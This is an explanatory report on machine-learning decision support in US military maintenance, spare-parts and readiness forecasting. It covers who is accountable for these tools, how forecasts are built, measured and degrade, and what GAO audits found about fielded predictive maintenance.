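# Machine-Learning Decision Support in Military Logistics and Readiness: Who Approves It, Who Keeps the Data and Who Answers for It

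## What are these tools, and who is responsible for what?

Armed forces use machine learning, software that learns patterns from past records and applies them to new cases, to forecast which parts will fail, what supplies a force will need and how ready its units will be. These tools usually serve as decision support, which means the software informs or recommends and a person decides. Most of the public record is American. The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, spends nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapon systems, according to *Military Readiness* (2022). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published that report, and in 2026 it gave a less exact figure of "tens of billions of dollars" for sustaining weapon systems.

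The money at stake depends on many small decisions like this one. A squadron's helicopter has a working gearbox, but a model trained on sensor readings and old repair records predicts a high chance that it will fail within fifty flying hours. If the squadron replaces it now, the helicopter spends a few days in the hangar, the squadron uses a scarce spare, and a gearbox with perhaps a year of life left goes back to the depot. If the squadron waits and the model is right, the gearbox fails in the air or at a distant airfield. GAO points out that the service may have to send both the parts and the people who can fit them to such an airfield.

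The squadron's commander, known in this field as the mission owner, makes the choice, and a mechanic then does the work. Many other people have contributed by the time the commander decides. Mechanics entered the repair records used to train the model, following rules set by a data steward. A vendor built the model, and a program manager bought it. A system owner keeps the software running on a network whose security risk an authorizing official has accepted. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) wrote the policy that all of them work under.

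### Five uses

GAO compares predictive maintenance with two older methods, using a tyre as the example. Reactive maintenance replaces the tyre after it fails. Preventive maintenance replaces it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Predictive maintenance uses sensor data and past records to replace it late enough to avoid waste but early enough to avoid a blowout. A single aircraft may get all three, for different components. Predictive maintenance does not always need machine learning, since a fixed limit on a vibration reading is sometimes enough.

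The US Army first used predictive maintenance on the AH-64 Apache attack helicopter in 2005, according to Military Times' *US Army turns to predictive maintenance to cut mishaps* (2023), and by early 2022 it had fitted the capability to 65% of its CH-47 Chinook cargo helicopters. On the UH-60 Black Hawk, software compares readings with maintenance thresholds and identifies parts that have begun to show a bad trend, an Army official told the Pentagon's inspector general, according to The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the Right Fit for Predictive Military Maintenance*.

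A second use is forecasting demand for spare parts, since a squadron can change a part early only if the spare is in stock. The consulting firm LMI tried this for the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies for all the services, by applying machine learning to the services' maintenance records and to data from a condition-monitoring programme. Demand is hard to forecast partly because stock is held at several levels, which hides what units consume. A depot that receives an order for forty filters cannot tell whether forty filters wore out or a warehouse was restocking. LMI's data showed only part of the demand, and the firm recommended that later models include consumption as well as orders at both the retail and wholesale levels.

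Fleet managers ask the broader question of how many aircraft will be fit to fly next month. The usual measure is the mission capable rate, which GAO defines as the percentage of total time when an aircraft can fly and perform at least one mission. A "fully mission capable" aircraft must be able to perform all of its missions, and only one F-35 fighter in four meets this stricter standard, according to the headline of Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). An availability tool might combine expected failures, spares on order and free repair slots to forecast either rate. The American fleet has more than 800 F-35s, so each percentage point represents about eight jets, and a forecast five points too high would overstate the number available by about forty. Comparing forecasts between services is also risky. Herrera (2020), in *The Fundamentals of Military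 Readiness*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, warns that each service calculates the mission capable rate differently, so an Air Force F-35 squadron's figure may not match a Navy squadron's even where the aircraft and missions are similar.

Forecasts of unit readiness cover people and training as well as equipment. Section 117 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Defense Department's readiness reporting system to include "predicted changes" in units' resources and capabilities, as well as their current state. The statute doesn't specify a method, so the prediction could come from a staff officer's estimate or from a model that combines the expected departures of trained mechanics with expected tank failures to predict that a battalion will have readiness problems in the spring.

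The fifth use is supply planning for a theatre of war, which means deciding how much fuel, ammunition and spare equipment to place where. The evidence is thinner than for maintenance. Inbound Logistics' *Enabling Smarter Government Logistics*, an opinion piece by a veteran of defence logistics, argues that AI can forecast demand and recommend where to put stock, while people question its assumptions and make the decision. The piece gives no fielded example of this, but it is more concrete about the obstacles. Each service uses its own logistics systems and data formats, and the Defense Logistics Agency took more than a year to give a federally funded research centre access to one segment of its energy data.

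### How the United States rates a unit's readiness

The department defines readiness as the ability of its forces to fight and meet the demands of their assigned missions. Commanders report on it through the Defense Readiness Reporting System. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the system gathers their submissions so that officials can analyse units across the services. Each report combines calculations with opinion, and a forecasting tool affects each differently. The breakdown below follows Herrera, who relied on a 2010 Army regulation. The Army reissued that regulation in 2022, so some details may have changed.

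| Rating | What goes into it | Counted or judged |
|---|---|---|
| P, personnel | People available, people both available and qualified for their posts, and senior people available, each as a share of the authorised number | Almost wholly counted |
| S, equipment on hand | Share of authorised critical items (tanks, in an armoured unit) and of other essential items that the unit holds or can get within 72 hours | Counted |
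| R, equipment condition | Share of critical items, and of other reportable equipment, that is fully mission capable | Counted |
| T, training | The commander's grade for each essential task: trained, needs practice or untrained | Judged, then converted to a number |
| C, overall resources | The lowest of P, S, R and T | Counted, but the commander may raise or lower it |
| Mission assessment | "Yes", "qualified yes" or "no" for each essential task, and then for the mission | Judged |

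P, S, R and T are each rated from 1 (best) to 4. If an area has several measures, its rating is the worst of them.

A unit's training rating is based on a percentage, but that percentage is calculated from the commander's judgement of each task. A trained task earns three points, one that needs practice earns two and an untrained one earns one. The total is then divided by the highest possible score. In Herrera's example, a unit with two trained tasks, two that need practice and one untrained scores 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. That would normally earn a T-2, but the single untrained task lowers the rating to T-3.

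The overall C rating describes how much of its wartime mission a unit could undertake. A C-1 unit could undertake all of it, C-2 most, and C-3 many parts but not all. A C-4 unit needs more people, equipment or training first, though it may have to carry out some portions with what it has. C-5 covers units going through a reorganisation or re-equipment ordered from above. Because the lowest area sets the overall rating, a good maintenance forecast can affect it greatly or not at all. Suppose a unit is rated P-1, S-1, R-2 and T-3. If a tool helps its mechanics reach R-1, the unit stays at C-3 because of its training. If broken equipment lowers the same unit to R-4, it falls to C-4 even if its training improves.

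The commander may depart from this result on professional judgement. The mission assessment depends even more on the commander's judgement, because no formula combines the grades for single tasks into an overall rating. The commander must still support that assessment with evidence that higher headquarters can see. A model with good records of people and equipment can therefore predict the counted ratings fairly directly, but to predict the rest it would have to predict what a particular commander will think.

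Congress monitors these departures through a written readiness report that the Secretary of Defense must send it twice a year. Section 482 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lists the report's contents. Until December 2024, they included a summary of each upgrade or downgrade that a commander had issued, with the commander's reasons. The Secretary now has to report only the total number of upgrades and the total number of downgrades in each armed force, not the reasons for them. Separately, section 117 requires units to report a change in overall readiness within 24 hours of the event that caused it.

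### From advice to automatic orders

Tools also differ in how much they leave to people. Those that leave the most only provide information. The Cipher Brief reports that the Air Force has two dashboards that track maintenance data for 16 weapon systems and feed a third, where staff make their forecast decisions. Other tools recommend a specific action, such as changing a particular gearbox within twenty flying hours. The Black Hawk software is a borderline case because it identifies a particular part but leaves the replacement to the maintainers.

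Some tools go beyond advice and handle orders. A tool may fill in an order for a new gearbox, with the part number, quantity and delivery date, and hold it until a supply clerk approves it. Or it may place the order itself. Only the second is full automation, and the difference shows when staff are too busy to act. An order awaiting approval is then never placed, while an automatic order goes through unless somebody stops it.

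The boundary is less firm in practice than on paper. A clerk who has three hundred drafted orders to clear before lunch may approve them all unread, in which case the approval adds very little. One tool can also work at several levels, ordering cheap filters by itself but only recommending a gearbox change. Supply rules also limit how useful a tool can be, because a forecast is of little use to a unit that may order a part only after the old one breaks. GAO found in 2022 that the services had begun efforts to let units order ahead of need.

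### The people and offices involved

The mission owner is the commander or functional head whose mission depends on a tool's output and who decides how to use it. For the gearbox, that is the squadron commander; for a stockpile plan, it might be the head of logistics at a regional headquarters. US cloud-security rules use the term differently. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), defines mission owners as "program managers" in the department's components who are responsible for setting up its systems on a commercial provider's cloud service. That definition does not cover a squadron commander who relies on a forecast to decide whether an aircraft flies. Anyone who reads that "the mission owner" must secure a system should check which meaning applies.

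A program manager runs a tool's purchase and development, including its budget, schedule and contract. The job can continue after delivery. In the status notes attached to GAO's *Military Readiness*, the Army said in May 2024 that the program office would monitor its predictive-maintenance systems and report on their results once they were in the field. The Army expected the first of these systems in fiscal year 2027.

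The system owner is the office that runs and maintains the software that holds a model or its data. Under DISA's guide, the owner must weigh the risks and benefits of a given security setting for its own system. If it omits a required setting, the authorizing official must approve the resulting risk. That official accepts the security risk of running the system on a military network, but doing so does not vouch for the accuracy of the model's forecasts.

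A data steward is responsible for the quality, definitions, protection and sharing of data in one domain, such as supply or personnel. The steward does not enter the records, and many errors can arise when others do. In *Data-Driven Decisions*, Myers (2023), a former chief data officer at the Army's aviation and missile command, describes a hypothetical battalion whose mechanics are overworked but whose records show them finishing jobs quickly with the people on hand. Higher officials see no shortage in the records, and the next document that sets the battalion's strength may allow it fewer mechanics. By then the person who made the entries may have moved to another post. A model trained on the same records would learn the same mistake.

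The CDAO, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, is in charge of data and AI policy for the whole department. It sets common rules, while people in the hangar decide what to do about a particular gearbox.

The vendor is the company that builds the model, hosts it or supplies the software around it. Its share of the security work depends on what the department buys. If the department rents only computing infrastructure, the cloud provider secures the physical hardware, and the program manager must secure everything above that, from the operating system to the application. If the department buys a finished application, the provider secures nearly all of it and the program manager sets the policy for its use. DISA requires a written service agreement that divides these duties. Whatever the split, the department remains responsible for protecting any data it cannot release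 to the public.

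## How is a forecast made, and how does it go bad?

A forecast for a helicopter gearbox begins with a table of past gearboxes. Each row describes one gearbox on one date: the hours it had flown, its sensor readings and the repairs mechanics had logged by then. The last column, which engineers call the label, shows whether the gearbox failed within the next thirty days. The model learns to predict this label from the rest of the row. The developer must make sure that the rest of the row contains only information available on its date. If a row for 1 March includes a repair note from 20 March, the model will look excellent in testing but do badly in the hangar, where nobody has the later note yet.

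The Air Force has used two feeds of data, one of past flight, maintenance and supply records and the other of sensor readings from aircraft and their components, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022). The right measure of usage depends on what wears the part out. Air Force forecasts of spare parts rest on flying hours, but *Sortie-based aircraft component demand rate to predict requirements* found that on certain aircraft the demand for repairable parts tracks the number of flights more closely. Landing gear, for example, wears with each landing, however long the flight was. A forecast of next year's demand also needs a forecast of next year's flying, which may be wrong. The research organisation RAND examined the difference between forecast and actual flying as one way to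 improve the Air Force's spares forecasts, at a time when the service spent about $4 billion a year buying and repairing aircraft parts.

Sensor readings need more work before a model can use them. Engineers usually reduce a gear's vibration to a few numbers called condition indicators. One that the US Army relied on, FM4, removes the frequencies that a healthy gear produces and measures how spiky the remaining signal is. (Formally, it is the average fourth power of the signal's deviations from its mean, divided by the square of its variance.) A healthy gear scores about 3, and the usual alarm threshold is between 5 and 7. A single damaged tooth produces sharp peaks, which raise the score. As the damage spreads, the whole signal gets stronger, the denominator grows and the score falls again, so a badly worn gear can look healthier than a slightly damaged one.

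Training then finds the combinations of inputs that tended to come before failures. In a civilian example, *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) trained models on data from 23,550 Scania trucks and kept about 10,000 others to check the results. Each truck had 107 sensor measurements of an engine component. These were running totals that only go up, so the researchers could use just the latest reading from each truck.

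For a gearbox in service, the trained model estimates the chance of failure within thirty days, for example 12%. A mechanic can't do much with that number alone, so somebody has to choose a threshold, perhaps 10%, above which the tool flags the gearbox and the squadron considers replacing it.

Machine learning does not always forecast much better than simpler statistics. In the RAND report *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) used past data for the A-10C attack aircraft to test how well it could predict which spares a deployed unit would need to support itself for thirty days. The Air Force's existing software, which assumes a probability distribution for failures, predicted the need for many parts poorly, and the machine-learning model did better. But when the researchers updated the existing method with data, it came quite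 close to the machine-learning model.

### Four measures of error

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 parts of one type, and 20 of them will fail within thirty days if nobody replaces them. The model flags 16 of the 20. Its sensitivity, the share of real failures it catches, is 80%. It also flags 49 of the 980 parts that would have lasted, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Even with those figures, the squadron receives 65 flags, of which only 16 are right. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is about 25%, so about three out of four parts that the mechanics pull out would have kept working. Healthy parts outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the model correctly classifies 947 of the 1,000 parts, while a model that never flagged anything would correctly classify 980.

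Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match actual failure rates. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred parts a 10% chance of failure each, about ten of them will fail. A model can rank parts perfectly from worst to best and still be poorly calibrated, for instance if every probability is twice as high as it should be.

A test can show how well an indicator detects damage without showing how often it raises false alarms. *Evaluation of Gear Condition Indicator Performance on Rotorcraft Fleet*, by Antolick, Branning and colleagues, reports tests of several indicators on gears with confirmed damage, mostly from Apache helicopters. The traditional version of one indicator, FM4, responded in 2 of the 12 cases with enough data. Another, the Sideband Index, responded in 13 of 14, a sensitivity of 93%. Because every gear was damaged, the tests could not measure false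 alarms.

The same researchers ran four versions of FM4 on 96 readings that the Army already knew were false alarms. The best version still raised the alarm on 66 of them, or 69%. The sample contained only known false alarms, so this rate does not apply to healthy gearboxes in general. But the Army had seen a very high number of false alarms on both the Black Hawk and the Apache, which made unnecessary work for mechanics and reduced crews' trust in the readings.

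### A tool that gets worse and still pays

Suppose a sensor feed changes and the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The tool now raises 59 flags instead of 65, a drop few people in a busy hangar would notice. Only 10 of those flags are right, and missed failures rise from 4 to 10.

Suppose an early replacement costs 1 unit, a failure costs 10, and replacement always prevents the failure.

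| | No tool | Healthy tool | Degraded tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 0 | 65 | 59 |
| Flags that are right | 0 | 16 | 10 |
| Missed failures | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Cost of early replacements | 0 | 65 | 59 |
| Cost of failures | 200 | 40 | 100 |
| Total cost | 200 | 105 | 159 |

The degraded tool has lost more than half of its savings, but using it still costs less than waiting for parts to break. If that is the only fallback, switching the tool off as soon as it gets worse would be a mistake. A better fallback could change the answer. If replacing parts at fixed intervals cost 140, the squadron should use the tool while it is healthy and switch to fixed intervals once it has degraded this far.

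Some kinds of degradation are much easier to see. If sensitivity stayed at 80% and the false-alarm rate doubled to 10%, the total cost would be 154, almost the same as in the table. But the squadron would get 114 flags instead of 65, and the mechanics would complain within a week.

### When should the squadron act?

The threshold follows from the same two costs. If replacing the part costs R and a failure costs F, waiting costs pF on average, where p is the probability of failure. Replacement is cheaper when pF is greater than R, so the squadron should replace the part when p is greater than R/F. With costs of 1 and 10, the threshold is 10%.

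Under this rule, the degraded tool still saves money. Replacing a whole group of flagged parts saves money if more than 10% of them would have failed. That share is the tool's precision, which was about 25% when the tool was healthy and is still 17% in its degraded state. With the false-alarm rate at 5%, sensitivity would have to drop to about 27% before the tool stopped saving money. The result depends heavily on the cost of failure, though. If a failure cost only three times as much as a replacement, even the healthy tool would lose money, costing 77 units against 60 for doing nothing.

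Dimidov and colleagues worked with far more lopsided penalties. The contest for which Scania's data was released gave 200 to 500 penalty points for underestimating a truck's wear and only 7 to 10 for overestimating it. With penalties like these, a truck is worth flagging even if it has only a few per cent chance of trouble. Their models averaged only about 25% accuracy across the five levels of wear, where random guessing would get 20%, but still achieved a lower total penalty than the best earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend training models to err towards predicting too many failures for parts that fail rarely and unpredictably.

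R and F are hard to estimate in practice, and they change. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) evaluates forecasts by the cost of the decisions they lead to, and its ideal is a replacement at the last possible moment before failure. Its calculation assumes that a spare is always available. A squadron with only one spare gearbox left faces a higher R, because using it now may ground another helicopter next week. If replacement prevents only 80% of failures, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 12.5%. And if mechanics will inspect the part again in two days, waiting may be better than the simple rule implies, since the squadron can still replace it then.

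The rule also depends on the model being well calibrated. If the model gives a 12% chance of failure to parts whose real chance is 6%, the squadron will replace parts it should have left alone.

### Why forecasts get worse

A trained model relies on patterns from the period when its data were collected. Drift is a change in the data, or in how the data relate to failure, that makes those patterns less accurate. For example, a new sensor might report higher vibration from the same gearbox, or gearboxes might begin to fail for a new reason, such as a bad batch of bearings.

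The Scania trucks are a clear example of changed data. Dimidov and colleagues found running totals that suddenly dropped and stayed low, which should be impossible. They attribute such drops to causes like a software update that altered the recorded values or a temporary disconnection of the transmitting device. They repaired the drops by adding the missing amount back to all later readings. They suspected that false upward jumps occurred too. These are much harder to find because the totals are supposed to rise, and a maintenance model would treat the extra increase as wear.

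Missing and late records also damage forecasts, but less visibly. Air Force officials told the Department of Defense Inspector General that incomplete and inaccurate data, and the lack of automatic, real-time data capture, had hampered their forecasts. Marine Corps officials said that organising data by hand caused delays. Even the historical data for the A-10C test required people to work through scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus. A developer usually trains a model on the completed history, including entries that mechanics made weeks late, but the tool in service has only the records that have arrived so far. It might rate a gearbox as healthy because nobody has yet typed in the report of metal chips in its oil.

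Changing a part's number can make its failure history missing or misleading. Suppose a manufacturer strengthens a gearbox and gives it a new number. If the software treats it as a new part, the model has no failures to learn from. If the software merges the two numbers, the model will predict that the strong gearbox fails like the weak one. The history can also mislead when the part number stays the same. Antolick and colleagues looked at gear indicators that compare each new reading with earlier ones. They noted that the helicopter's on-board system does not register when mechanics have replaced the gearbox, so it would go on comparing the new gearbox with the old one's history.

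In wartime, aircraft may fly more often and in worse conditions, while mechanics skip inspections and parts fail in ways that the training data hardly contain. Zhang and colleagues warn that AI cannot make up for the scarcity of wartime data and is bad at estimating very rare failures, which may become more common in war. Regular retraining would help a model adapt, but only after enough new failures have occurred to train it.

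War would cause trouble even if the error rates held steady. If 60 of the 1,000 parts were about to fail, instead of 20, a tool with the same 80% sensitivity and 5% false alarm rate would raise 95 flags and miss 12 failures, three times as many as before. The squadron would need 30 more spares. Precision would rise to about 51%, so a monthly report that tracked only precision would show the tool getting better.

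Vendor updates are in principle the easiest cause to prevent, because somebody chooses to install them. A new version may be better on average but worse for one squadron's aircraft. It may also change what the scores mean. If the old version gave a worn gearbox a score of 12% and the new one gives it 8%, a 10% threshold no longer flags it. The update has then changed the unit's policy in practice, even though the threshold is still 10%.

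### What an early replacement hides

Whoever monitors the tool is responsible for catching these problems by comparing the flags with what happened, but this is much harder once mechanics act on the flags. If they replace all 65 flagged parts, they remove the 16 that were about to fail and the 49 that were not while all of them still work. The squadron sees 4 failures among the unflagged parts and cannot tell from those whether the tool prevented 16 failures or none.

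When sensitivity drops to 50%, the squadron sees 10 failures instead of 4. The increase is cause for concern, but it could have another explanation. If heavier flying meant that 50 parts were due to fail, a tool that still had 80% sensitivity would also miss 10.

Retraining the model on these records can make its forecasts worse. If the developer labels the removed parts "did not fail", the model learns to treat the warning signs as harmless. Labelling them all "failed" trains it to treat its past alarms as correct. Leaving the parts out is also risky. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) explains why, using machines that a factory replaces at fixed intervals. The longest-lasting machines are the most likely to be still running at the replacement date, so a dataset of only observed failures contains too many short lives. A planner who relies on it will replace machines too often.

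The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts a removed part as having survived at least until its removal. Suppose two of ten gearboxes fail at 100 hours, mechanics remove four working ones at 200 hours, and one of the remaining four fails at 300 hours. The estimated chance of lasting beyond 100 hours is 8/10. Of the four still under observation at 300 hours, three survive, so the estimated chance of lasting beyond 300 hours is 8/10 × 3/4, or 60%. Someone who looked only at the three failures would conclude that no gearbox lasts beyond 300 hours.

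The method assumes that removals are unrelated to how close a part is to failing. This is reasonable when a factory replaces every machine on the same date. A predictive tool breaks the assumption because it is designed to pick out the parts that seem closest to failure. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) addresses this kind of selection by estimating what would have happened to each machine under different maintenance schedules, and adds artificial examples of the outcomes nobody observed. These estimates can help, but they depend on the records containing the reasons for each decision. If a mechanic replaced a pump because it sounded wrong and never wrote that down, the model cannot correct for it.

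Much research avoids the problem of early replacements because of the data it uses. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, tested its method on FD001 and FD004, two datasets from a NASA engine benchmark. That benchmark runs its engines to failure and contains no maintenance actions, as *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) points out. Every engine's time to failure is therefore known, which is never true of a working fleet. Good results on the benchmark are weak evidence that a method can cope with records full of early replacements. A real fleet's training data may also lack the worst failures, because a crash can destroy the latest sensor data.

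Engineers can recover part of the missing evidence through a teardown inspection, in which they take the removed gearbox apart and look for the damage the model predicted. When the Army did this with helicopter gearboxes, engineers sometimes found unusual wear patterns that had set off the alarm but did not make the gearbox unsafe. Without the teardowns, the Army could have counted those alarms as successes.

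For this to work, engineers must receive the part with its history. The Inspector General found in 2022 that the Department of Defense had no common supply code for parts that mechanics had removed because of a forecast. The Air Force was coding such parts as incomplete, and the Navy was coding them as broken. A depot might test the part, find that it worked and return it to stock. The department's *Approved Defense Logistics Management Standards Change 1434* therefore created code U, for working parts with "limited remaining life before failure", and called for engineering analysis to confirm that the forecasts are effective. DPAS's *Condition Code U ADC 1434* (2023), a request to add the code to warehouse software, dates the change to 5 September 2023.

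Code U does not specify how to plan around these parts. During the review, an Air Force commenter warned that early removals would distort the normal time from use to failure, causing the service's repair-planning software to miscalculate how many repaired parts the service needed. The official reply was that this was an internal matter for the Air Force. Another comment pointed out that the service's spare-parts forecasting system did not yet account for parts with limited remaining life. The reply acknowledged that work remained. It cited an earlier suggestion that five years of data would be ideal for an accurate forecast, and called that "unacceptable".

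A teardown can show that a gear tooth has a crack, but not whether the crack would have caused a failure in ten days or two hundred. For a part that can fail safely, such as a cabin fan, a unit could investigate this by leaving a random sample of flagged parts in place as a comparison group and watching them closely. Out of 20 flagged fans, about 5 should fail if the tool is working properly and 3 or 4 if it has degraded as in the example, but chance could easily produce that difference. A single squadron will never have enough flagged parts to tell the two cases apart, so the test would have to run across a fleet.

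Maintainers should not leave a suspect gearbox in a flying helicopter just to collect data. For critical parts, engineers could run removed ones to failure on a test stand, or the service could introduce the tool in some squadrons before others and compare them. Air Force and Army officials reported that maintainers were reluctant to replace parts that still worked, so the flagged parts they left in place form an accidental comparison group. But maintainers presumably leave in the parts that look healthiest, and the survival of those parts would make the tool look worse than it is. The problem will grow as forecasts come into wider use. In December 2022, according to GAO, the services were not yet regularly replacing parts based on them.

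### Why a unit is harder to forecast than a gearbox

Whether a gearbox fails within thirty days is a matter of fact, but a unit's readiness rating is partly its commander's opinion, so two commanders could report the same battalion differently. A model trained on their reports will learn the commanders' rating habits along with the state of their units. When an optimistic commander replaces a cautious one, the forecast may go wrong even though the unit has not changed. Engineers can take a gearbox apart to see whether it failed, but they cannot check a readiness rating that way. A demanding exercise gives some independent evidence, but it tests only certain tasks on certain days.

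A forecast can also change the report it predicts. Suppose a tool predicts in January that a tank battalion will fall to R-4, the worst rating for equipment condition, by March. The brigade sends extra mechanics and spares, and in March the battalion reports R-2. The forecast was useful, but in the records it looks badly wrong. Conversely, a forecast may look accurate partly because a commander read it. A commander inclined to upgrade a unit from C-3 to C-2 may see that headquarters already expects C-3 and decide not to argue.

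Engineers can at least examine a gearbox after it has been replaced. To judge a readiness forecast, analysts would need to know what the tool predicted, who saw the prediction and what they did about it. They could also run a trial in which they withhold forecasts from some units and compare the predictions with what happened. But some commanders would then miss a useful warning, and there are far fewer battalions than gearboxes to learn from.

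### Language models can invent the answer

A part-failure model always answers the same question with a number, which may be too high or too low, but a language model, which generates text by predicting likely words, can also invent events and records. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as tools that vendors advertise for writing briefings, draft reports and explanations for military staff. When asked about a gearbox's history, a language model may make up an inspection date, a part number or a whole repair, and the invented detail reads as smoothly as the true ones around it.

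Sensitivity and false-alarm rates do not measure a language model's errors well, because there is no fixed list of possible answers to count, so someone has to check each claim against its source. Connecting the model to the maintenance database reduces the danger, but the model may still mix up two aircraft or fill a blank field with something plausible. Software can reject a part number that does not exist, but it has more trouble catching a real one that belongs to the wrong helicopter. Errors can also arise when forecasting models and language models are used together. For example, a forecasting model may give a gearbox a 12% chance of failure, and a language model may summarise this for the commander as "likely to fail". The commander then never sees the original forecast, which may have been perfectly calibrated.

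## How well have the tools worked in service?

The fullest public answer comes from a GAO audit that ran from November 2021 to December 2022. It covered the ground vehicles, ships, submarines and aircraft of the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force. It excluded the Coast Guard, the Space Force, uncrewed systems, weapons that the department was still acquiring, and the F-35, which GAO covers in other reports.

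The policy was already twenty years old. In a 2002 memorandum, the department directed the services to evaluate and adopt predictive maintenance to reduce unscheduled repairs and keep more equipment available. Under a formal instruction issued in 2007, each service had to name a single office to lead the work, fund it, monitor outcomes and begin using predictive maintenance on existing weapons wherever technically feasible and beneficial.

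By June 2022, no service had fully adopted predictive maintenance on any weapon system. GAO's best-known finding, that the services did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts, came from the Inspector General's audit that month. The Army had installed the technology on every Apache and Black Hawk, but it did not regularly use forecasts to replace parts or postpone scheduled maintenance on any of its aircraft, and some Army officials still considered the technology somewhat experimental. Navy and Marine Corps aircraft were in the same position.

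Work on other equipment was still small in scale. The Marine Corps started in 2020 with ten trucks of each of two kinds. The Navy had pilot projects on three destroyers, but only the USS Mason had tested how a crew responded to the software's prompts. The Air Force had begun in 2016 and was adding a few components at a time on each aircraft. On the KC-135 tanker, it started with a limited number of parts in 2019. Aircraft were generally ahead because some had carried suitable sensors since 2002.

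So little happened partly for organisational reasons. The 2007 instruction called for one lead office per service, but in 2022 the Army and Marine Corps each had three, and the Navy and Air Force each had two. Mechanics at one base also told GAO that documenting predictive maintenance separately took time away from more urgent jobs, and Army units did not have enough portable computers to download the sensor data.

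Sometimes the mechanics were right to be sceptical. In the first trial aboard the Mason, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. After the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, they acted on more of the prompts. That is encouraging, but either change could have contributed, so the result doesn't show how much the forecasts had improved.

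### What the services reported saving

The services did give GAO examples of success, and some of the numbers are large.

| Equipment | What the service reported |
|---|---|
| Army UH-60 Black Hawk | $215 million in avoided costs and 5,324 maintenance hours freed over six years |
| Army CH-47 Chinook | $24 million in avoided costs and 6,237 maintenance hours freed |
| Army trucks and other wheeled vehicles (about 2,500) | $24 million in avoided costs over six years |
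| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | 69% fewer maintenance hours and 32% less down time after 18 months |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | $100 million in avoided costs over five years, and an estimated 29 emergency landings avoided |
| Navy F/A-18 family (about 400 aircraft) | $110 million in avoided costs since 2019 |
| Air Force B-1 bomber (ten aircraft) | $5 million saved in two years |
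| Air Force C-5 transport (eight aircraft) | $1.2 million in avoided costs and 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance eliminated in under two years |

GAO attributes all these figures to the services, whose officials acknowledged that the figures were based on limited experience. Most are "cost avoidances", meaning money that a service believes it would otherwise have spent. Calculating one requires estimating what would have happened without the tool, which is difficult because replacing a part early removes most of the evidence of when it would have failed.

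The Black Hawk savings figure depends heavily on how it was estimated. If the Army had saved $215 million only by freeing 5,324 hours of work, each hour would have been worth about $40,000. The same calculation for the Chinook gives about $3,800. Mechanics' time costs far less than either amount, so nearly all of the savings must come from something else, such as cheaper repairs or avoided accidents. The Army reported spending 16% less on Black Hawk parts and 23% less on Chinook parts, which would account for some of the savings.

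Several of the best results also had little to do with predicting when a particular part would fail. The $100 million for the H-1 came from changing the maintenance intervals for main rotor gearboxes and other components. In Hawaii, an Army transport company saved 6,100 hours of labour in 2018 by adjusting the schedule for routine jobs like oil changes. That is more than the Army reported for the Black Hawk over six years. GAO counts this as predictive maintenance because the Army used data to decide on the new schedule, and the change was clearly worth making. But the oil is still changed at fixed intervals, so the savings don't show whether a model can identify the rare gearbox that is about to break.

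The safety examples are closer to that test. Sensors on an Apache detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and the commander of the Army's aviation and missile command said the warning may have saved two lives and the helicopter. The Army credits predictive maintenance with preventing four accidents in all, each of which would have destroyed an aircraft, killed or permanently disabled someone, or done at least $2 million of damage. The Navy's evidence covers more events. Crews of its F/A-18 family had 13 episodes of oxygen or pressure trouble in fiscal year 2010 and 165 in 2017. After the Navy introduced a monitoring tool in 2019, it reported that episodes fell by about 80%. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but nobody can tell how much of it the tool caused without a comparison group of similar aircraft that flew without it.

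### What they did not measure

Department policy required the services to monitor how predictive maintenance affected availability, safety, cost and unscheduled work. GAO found that the services mostly relied on existing fleet statistics and professional judgement. Army aviation officials said they could attest to the benefits but lacked a specific measure, or enough historical data, to show that predictive maintenance had caused them. Marine Corps officials said they were not tracking their measures effectively, and the Air Force had not adopted any measures.

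The Navy had gone furthest, setting goals for breakdown repairs to make up only 20% of maintenance on the F/A-18 and 38% on its destroyers, with predictive work taking a larger share. But a bad tool could help to meet these goals. For example, a squadron might do 100 maintenance jobs, 40 of them repairs after a breakdown. If a useless tool prompted it to replace 60 healthy parts as well, breakdown repairs would fall from 40% of the work to 25%, even though the number of breakdowns had not changed.

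GAO made sixteen recommendations, the same four for each service. By January 2026 it had closed nine of them, according to its running record of the department's responses.

| | One office in charge | Implementation plan | Measures and goals | Monitoring and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Done, February 2024 | Done, April 2024 | Open; Army expected it might happen in 2027 | Open; first systems expected in fiscal year 2027 |
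| Marine Corps | Done, January 2025 | Open | Open | Open |
| Navy | Done, January 2025 | Done, October 2024 | Done, October 2024 | Done, April 2025 |
| Air Force | Done, April 2023 | Done, May 2023 | Open; Air Force expected to finish by December 2025 | Open; Air Force expected to finish by June 2026 |

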